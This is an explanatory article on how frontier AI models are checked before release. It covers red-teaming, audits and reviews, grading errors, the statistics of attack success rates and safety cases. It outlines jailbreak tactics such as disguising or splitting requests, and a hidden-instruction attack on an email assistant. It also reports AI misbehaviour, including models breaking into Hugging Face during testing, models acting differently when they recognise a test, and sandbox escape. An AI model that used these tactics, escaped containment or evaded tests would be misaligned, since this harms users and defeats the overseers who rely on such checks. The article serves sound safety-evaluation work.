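# Checking AI models before release: red-teaming, audits and reviews, and why they fall behind as models improve

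## What is checked before an AI model is released, and who checks it?

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangers before releasing them to the public. Their own staff, and sometimes outsiders, try to make a new model misbehave (red-teaming), compare the model and the company's practices with stated requirements (predeployment audits), and judge whether the evidence justifies a release (internal and external review). These are the four main forms of ex-ante oversight, which means checking an AI system for problems before anyone uses it.

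Checks before release look for harms ranging from biased answers to mass casualties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It focuses on severe harms, which OpenAI defines to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, for instance of voters; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

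The "treadmill effect" is the need to keep building new tests as models improve just to maintain the same level of assurance. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the phrase without defining it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 standard tests for language models and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

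### Where the practice comes from

In Cold War military exercises, a red team played the Soviet side and looked for weaknesses in American plans. Computer security firms later used the name for attackers hired to break into a client's network as a criminal might. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019, it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months while it watched for misuse. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, name this staged release as a notable early check, along with the red-teaming of GPT-4, for which OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts before the launch in March 2023. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would test their systems before release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*,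 doubted that self-regulation would be enough. They proposed standards under which the results of a risk assessment would determine whether and how a company deploys a model, with outside experts scrutinising the model and the company monitoring it after deployment. Virtually all major AI labs now red-team their models before release, according to TIME, but *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that evaluation methods have not kept pace with the models.

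### One model, from training to release

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on set tasks. They periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Test results from one checkpoint may not hold for later ones, because further training can add abilities or weaken good behaviour. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) recommends safety evaluation at several points in development, since early and late tests serve different purposes.

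OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. The developer's own testers can test checkpoints at this stage with automated evaluations and early red-teaming.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites the breach as evidence that some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge during tests. OpenAI wrote in August that it had paused some work in its research clusters straight after the incident, including runs in which a model could execute code. By late September, the company was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that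 developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes that standard as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for it, so formal review during training is still new.

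The next stage is internal deployment, when staff use the model for their own work, often well before the public can, and the developer can watch how it behaves on real tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several methods relevant to this stage: fixed tests, monitoring of training and of staff use, simulated deployment, and "adversarial auditing", which stress-tests the model and so sounds closer to red-teaming than to an audit against criteria. Staff use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure, and that the company paused access.

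The rules for letting a company's own staff use a model have been looser than those for releasing it. OpenAI's governance framework covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. In November 2026, OpenAI described one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

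The fullest set of checks comes before public release. At OpenAI, it starts with automated evaluations, which measure proxies for dangerous abilities against score levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed a danger threshold. A high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI follows up with more expensive checks, such as red-teaming by human experts and tests by third parties. The company also treats the result of a single round of elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools and prompts may draw out more later.

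All this evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the panel recommends what safeguards a release needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the release goes ahead, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undo that judgement. It publishes details of its assessments in a system card, a report accompanying the model. After launch, it monitors use and investigates incidents. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether the risk report needs an update.

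### Four checks on one claim

Suppose a developer claims that its new model, with all safeguards on, will not help a beginner make a nerve agent.

A red team tries to get help that the model is supposed to refuse, by disguising the request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or switching languages. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, on the version it means to release, and whether the results meet the standard it set. Internal reviewers read both sets of findings and recommend releasing the model, delaying it or adding safeguards. An external reviewer examines the reasoning behind that recommendation and may disagree.

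| Check | What it examines | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | How the model and its safeguards behave under deliberate attack | Staff, hired experts, specialist organisations | Attacks that worked, transcripts, often an attack success rate |
| Predeployment audit | Whether the model or the developer's practices match stated claims or criteria | Internal or outside auditors | Findings on each claim or criterion |
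| Internal review | Whether the evidence as a whole justifies the next step | The developer's own staff and managers | A recommendation, a decision and the reasons for it |
| External review | The same question as internal review | People outside the developer | An opinion that the developer did not write |

Red-teamers create new evidence, while reviewers mostly weigh evidence that others have gathered. Auditors can do both. Manheim and colleagues say audits can be used to explain what is happening inside a system and to verify that it meets requirements. They want auditors to examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product, partly because someone who tampers with the training data may leave no trace that a tester could find in the final model.

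In practice, one outside team may do several of these jobs. In September 2026 OpenAI published a list of what it wants from outside assessors, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors should check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up (external review), whether its conditions were followed (audit), and whether the safeguards survive jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round them (red-teaming).

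### Staff, contractors and independent outsiders

The developer's own testers can start earliest. They can access checkpoints, training records and versions of the model without safeguards, and talk to the people who built it, but they work for a company that wants to release the model.

Outside contractors bring skills that the developer may lack and have some distance from its plans. FAR.AI says in *Model evaluation* that it red-teams frontier models for several developers, before and after release. But the developer usually decides what contractors may examine, for how long and with what kind of access. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model, when they used to get weeks. Publication can also have conditions. Under the principles that Constantin describes, developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions.

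Independent outsiders, such as academics working without a contract, choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's permission. But most of them get access to a model only when the public does, so their work, though valuable, comes too late to count as a check before release. Examining an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement unless a law compels access, so reviewers at that stage vary in how independent they are of the developer.

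Developers have begun to offer closer access through embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An earlier report by the same journalist, Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), raised doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. External review also remains partly at the developer's discretion. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company "may" seek input from outside experts but is not required to do so for every release.

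### Finding a problem and being able to fix it

When a red team finds a working jailbreak, someone else has to retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or hold back the release.

Manheim and Homewood base their account of AI supervision on the difference between control and oversight. They take it from research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, limit or stop an action and oversight means watching what others do. In AI, they use "control" for operational measures that act before or during use to prevent failures, such as sandboxes, programmed limits and training that makes a model refuse certain requests. They generally define oversight as something that either happens after the event or belongs to management and governance. Red-teaming does not fit neatly into either category, because it takes place before use but does not itself constrain the model. They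 class it as "preventative active oversight" and add that preventative oversight "ultimately requires control".

The same framework also includes two kinds of oversight after release. While a system is running, people can monitor it and escalate problems to someone with authority to step in, though institutions may respond too slowly. Afterwards, investigators can study logs, publish what went wrong and assign liability. This works tolerably well when people can reverse the damage. For example, a bank that spots a fraud in time can cancel the payment (Manheim and Homewood), but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. The case for checking in advance is therefore strongest for harms that are severe and permanent.

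Some other risks may be easier to address by monitoring a model after release than by evaluating it beforehand. OpenAI takes this view of manipulation, including influence operations. An influence campaign depends on who uses the model, whom they target and at what scale, and testers see little of that before release.

A check before release can only prevent something if the people who receive the findings are able to act on them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the company's restructuring. The group quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had many other times asked for more information or data before its final review.

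## How is a red-teaming exercise run, and what does its result prove?

Companies mean very different things when they say they have red-teamed a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises differed in why they were run, what they tested, who the testers were, what resources the testers had and how the organisers used the results. Some companies ran a single round, while others used early findings to decide where to look next. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases.

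Most exercises follow roughly the same steps. The organisers choose a threat model, recruit testers and decide what access and instructions to give them. The testers attack the model and someone grades its responses. The developer then fixes what it can, tests again and turns the most useful attacks into repeatable tests.

### Choosing a threat model

A threat model states who or what could cause which harm, and by which route. CSET, in its guidance on designing these exercises, treats it as the choice that shapes all the others, because it determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a harmful output. For example, if an office assistant can read and send a company's email, an outsider might hide instructions in a message so that the assistant sends them private files. The assistant might also destroy something important while working for an employee, with no attacker involved. An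 exercise that counts only leaked files will reveal little about the risk of such destruction.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses what to test. Ideally, each area of testing starts with a question about what the risk is, whom it threatens and who or what poses it. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and expect the model to have improved in particular areas. Outside experts then refine or expand these priorities.

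A narrow threat model, such as help with one class of weapon, lets testers probe in depth and makes their results easier to grade. A broad one, such as "harmful" behaviour of any kind, leaves more room for unexpected findings, and Feffer and colleagues found that it was more common. But testers with a broad brief can still search narrowly. Some who were short of time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Even a long list of threats leaves out failures that no one thought to test for.

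### Testers, access and instructions

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of red team: handpicked experts, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and language models that attack other models or themselves. Experts usually had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without guardrails. Crowds had strict time limits and mostly went for easy attacks, so they may not have tried harder ones. But a crowd can include people from many countries and backgrounds, which helps when the risk is biased or offensive output.

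The right mix of testers depends on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power or act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. Testers' expertise and time affect what they can find. The work also carries risks for testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

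The organisers also choose which version of the model to test. An early version without safeguards can reveal the model's abilities and possible new risks, but it is harder to use, may not show everything the model can do, and differs from the product the public will get. A later version with safeguards shows which risks remain. Only the released product has every protection in place, including account bans and monitoring for abuse, but by then the public is already using it.

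If the aim is to test the guardrails, CSET suggests giving testers a guarded and an unguarded version of the model to compare. If testers cannot get dangerous help from the unguarded version either, their failure against the guarded one is not evidence that the guardrails work.

Testers' instructions can be open or structured. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for new risks, and gives them set topics and a fixed reporting format when it wants comparable results. Testers may work through an API, which lets them run attacks by script, or through the ordinary chat window, which is closer to what users will see. They usually record the prompt, the response, the type of problem, how serious it is and how they judged that.

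### Attacking by hand and by machine

A human red-teamer writes a request, reads the reply and adjusts the next attempt, perhaps by changing the wording or adding a cover story. In automated red-teaming, a program or another AI model writes the attacks, often thousands of them, and software usually grades the replies.

Human testers are good at noticing problems that nobody asked them to look for. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Testers of DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexual images, which OpenAI then strengthened before release. According to Ahmad and colleagues, human testing is most useful where there is no reliable benchmark yet and too little experience with a new system to design one. But it is slow and expensive,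 and it becomes harder as models improve, because testers need more knowledge to judge the answers.

Automated attacks are cheaper to repeat and cover more ground. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares automated and human red-teaming on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights. The system it describes starts from a set of known attacks, has a language model write variations and keeps those that work better or add variety. With the same number of queries, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while human experts found 12 and an existing automated method found 23. This is one study of one fairly small model, by the people who built the winning system. It also measures how many problems each method finds, which is a poor guide to whether an automated system would have found something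 like the voice imitation.

The software that testers use also limits what they can find. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools, which ranged between two types. Benchmark-style tools, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a ready-made set of attacks with little effort, but they have a fixed threat model and cannot follow up on an interesting reply. Evaluation harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, let testers build their own exercise if they can supply the data and write the code. A team without programmers may have to accept whatever threat model comes with the tool.

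Many exercises combine people and machines, with people finding a new kind of attack and software producing variations of it. Public competitions also provide variety and scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, describes a competition in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. They succeeded in 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%), but only 1,179 participants ever broke a model, so a small red team could easily consist of people who would have found nothing.

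### Grading the answers

The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which testers get the behaviour they are trying to provoke. People, simple software or AI models can judge which attempts succeeded. Human graders can understand context, but they are slow and may disagree about borderline cases. Simple software that looks for certain words, such as an apology that signals a refusal, is cheap to run and consistent, but it can mistake an unusually worded refusal for compliance. AI graders handle meaning better than word-matching and work faster than people, but they also make mistakes. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used AI graders. None had explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were.

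In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters. They ran 25 categories of attack from Garak against three models: Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category and repeated each run three times, which produced about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's own graders, most of which follow fixed rules, scored every response, and then an AI grader, Grok-4.1, scored them again. Since the attacks and responses were the same, any difference in the results came from the graders.

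The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one. The researchers then had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier scores. It agreed with Garak's graders 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89% of the time. A reported attack success rate could vary by up to ±33% depending on the grader.

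The 72% and 89% figures measure agreement with another AI model, GPT-5.2, so they are only as reliable as that model's judgements. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%, which is reassuring, but the sample was small and only one person checked it. The study also doesn't support using AI graders in every category. The simple graders did better in four of the 22 categories, and a majority vote among three AI graders was slightly less accurate than the best one alone. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the researchers replaced the simple graders in 17 categories and kept them in the other five.

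Grading errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with a formula. If the true success rate is *a*, the grader correctly flags a share *t* of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of failed attacks, then the expected measured rate is

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

In their example, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it misses more successes on one system, which gives a measured rate of 46%, and raises more false alarms on the other, which gives 60%. Similarly, in practice, two kinds of automated grader often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

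Even with a perfect grader, a high success rate is not a sign of danger if the prompts are badly chosen. The same researchers looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge their subscribers. They judged that only one of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity would clearly do so if the model complied.

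A developer could also measure how much work an attack takes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent a particular route to disaster. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests succeed over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). If a real attacker would have lost an account during the attempt, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one.

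The developer then estimates how many people would be willing to spend that long, and how much harm they could do. This is more relevant to a release decision, because a jailbreak that takes five minutes is a bigger problem than one that takes five months. But the result depends on expert guesses about attackers' patience and skill, and on the red-teamers being at least as capable and motivated as real attackers.

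### Fixing, retesting and keeping the attacks

After an exercise, the developer has to decide which findings are problems. At OpenAI, staff compare the findings with existing policies. If no policy applies, they either write one or change how they want the model to behave.

After making fixes, a developer can retest the model by rerunning the attacks that succeeded. This shows whether the fixes block those attacks, but the model may have learned to refuse particular wording without becoming any safer. Published attacks have worked by putting a request in the past tense, in another language or in code. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore recommends that developers also report how well the model resists kinds of attack held back for testing.

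Developers can build automated tests from successful attacks. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers, had GPT-4 write similar ones, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote requests that broke its rules. The company can run such a test quickly and cheaply on each new version. But a fixed test only covers problems that someone has already found, so it can supplement new red-teaming but not replace it.

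Because results go out of date as a model changes, Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release, using new jailbreaks from social media and black markets as real attackers would. If the estimated risk approached the limit, the developer would repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

### One success, many attempts

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, provided that the grader was right. Sometimes that is enough. If a red-teamer gets working instructions for a weapon, the developer knows it has a problem without measuring how often the attack works. But one success does not show how common the failure is, and a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe.

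The number of attempts matters a great deal. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, reaching the same 63% takes 1,000 attempts.

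In November 2026, Gray Swan measured a 1.4% chance of breaking the chemical weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who tried 100 times would have a 76% chance of breaking through at least once, but real attempts are neither. An average of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating a failed attack but would soon succeed by trying different ones. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and may lose their accounts before they reach 100 attempts.

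Researchers often compare success rates without allowing for the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts at each harmful request and counted as successful if any response was harmful, while the older attack was judged on a single response. With 392 attempts, an attack with a 1% chance of success each time would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

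They also tried repeating harmful requests, with no jailbreak, on Meta's Llama 2 7B. With 50 attempts per request and a setting that makes the model's answers more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different graders. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

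Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated requests many more times in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models that their developers had trained to be safe. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. The number of samples could also change how models ranked, as Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples but less safe after 1,000. Rare harmful answers can still reach users, because a popular model answers far more than 10,000 questions a day, even though a single user is unlikely to repeat one question that often.

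### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate *p* could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not turn up in a small sample. To find how high it could plausibly be, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

If a large number of trials, *n*, produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This is called the "rule of three." After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

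Kaur applies this reasoning to existing safety tests. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. The table shows how often a test of that size would find no failures at different failure rates, and how many trials would make that false reassurance unlikely.

| True failure rate | Failures in 10 million conversations | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Trials needed to cut that chance below 5% |
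|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Such a test is good evidence against common failures. After 520 clean trials, the odds that a model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% are about 14 times higher, but the odds that it fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1% are only 1.3 times higher. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds that the rate is half as high.

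How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to conclude that the model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and more than 92,000 to conclude that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%.

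Showing that one model is safer than another is harder still. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testers using AdvBench would detect that drop less than a quarter of the time. Developers seldom publish enough data for outsiders to do these calculations. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

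### Why even that bound can fail

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the model will meet in use. Red-teaming rarely meets this assumption. Testers often write many versions of a few basic prompts, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Kaur gives an example with 25 versions of each prompt and a modest correlation between the results. There, 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.3%.

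Test prompts may also look very different from what users write. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This shows only that the test prompts do not represent ordinary use. They may be closer to what real attackers write, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

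Small changes in wording can greatly affect how likely a model is to answer a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording, even thousands of times, would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

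Graders are another source of error. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, finding no failures in 3,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.2%, twice the usual bound. Running more trials will not reveal a kind of harmful answer that the grader always misses.

Finally, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or in the right way. A thousand weak attacks could all fail against a model that a skilled attacker would break in an afternoon. Kaur suggests checking the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample from someone with the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of the safe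 ones, failure raises the odds by only half. A high attack success rate against unsafe models therefore makes a good test only if the attacks succeed much less often against safe ones.

Kaur also warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start from scratch. By that standard, many expert red-teaming exercises have a sample size in single figures, so the rule of three is of little use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a method that works well on the known model may fail on the new one.

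### Forecasting rare failures

Developers cannot run billions of tests before release, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, developed at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with outside collaborators. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a harmful answer. This method estimates the probability that a query will produce one, called its elicitation probability, which can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless.

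Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. The method predicts how high the largest probabilities will be as the number of queries grows. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it. For example, they can use 1,000 queries to estimate the highest elicitation probability to expect among 100,000. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

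To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to get instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

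In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling whole answers and judging them. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. It also did well at forecasting how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

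Directly measuring a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers still takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from that version and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with only 500. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers could use it only with the developer's help, and any mistakes the grader makes carry over into the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and proposes better ways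 to score such estimates.

These methods let developers learn more from a small test, but the prompts still need to be realistic. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated real-world queries from the same source, and checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the sample size. They did not study what happens when users make new kinds of request or attackers change tactics. They suggest that developers could build test sets from past use or small trial releases, and update the forecasts after launch as real queries come in.

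## What do audits and reviews add to red-teaming?

A red team tests how a model behaves under attack. It cannot tell from the model's replies whether the company will release the same version, keep the filters on after launch or show its board the worst results. Auditors and reviewers look for evidence of this in documents, logs and interviews, and judge whether it supports the company's claims.

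METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the survey. METR also thought that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before automating it completely.

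On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because it had run its own tests since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. Red-teaming Opus 4.6 would not have revealed the miscounted answer.

### Release gates and safety cases

A release gate is a point that a model cannot pass until someone approves it. OpenAI says in its account of 18 November 2026 that it relies on a different main protection at each stage. During research, frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. When staff start using the model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) and monitors it closely. When the public gets access,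 OpenAI also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

Reviewers therefore need different evidence at each gate. Knowing that a sandbox contained a model during training does little to help them decide whether the model will behave well once an engineer gives it access to the company's code. If the model behaves well when a few thousand staff use it, that is weak evidence about what criminals could do with it.

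Some rules for releasing a model depend on how dangerous its abilities are. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach that level, and ran more evaluations before deciding. The rating determined which safeguards the release needed, so a mistake in it could have led to the wrong safeguards even if everyone followed the rules.

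A safety case makes such decisions easier to check. Its writers state a main claim, break it into smaller ones and give evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that a training run cannot harm anyone outside the company. One smaller claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet, supported by network records and failed attempts to get out. Another might be that staff would quickly notice an escape, supported by drills. Reviewers can then challenge the weakest step, and a single successful escape would show which part of the argument no longer holds.

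OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate misaligned behaviour. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A well-organised safety case can also be wrong, because its writers choose which claims to include. If they leave out a route to disaster, the evidence for their other claims will not reveal it.

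Companies can have some employees write the argument and others review it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first risk report of this kind, concluded that the risk of sabotage by its own models was very low but not fully negligible. Two Anthropic researchers who were not among the main authors wrote an internal review, which was published alongside a separate review by METR. Readers can see where the internal reviewers disagreed with the company's case, although those reviewers still worked for the company.

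Managers can also change the rules that reviewers apply. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that a separate compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy might report full compliance just after the company weakened that policy.

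### An internal audit department

Reviewers who report to the managers planning a release will find it hard to tell the board that those managers are wrong. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, for example, can use its power over releases well only if it hears about safety concerns. Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit department that reports problems directly to the board.

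*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could copy the arrangement. A chief audit executive identifies the company's greatest risks and proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. The auditors then examine some combination of the model, the systems around it and the way the company makes decisions.

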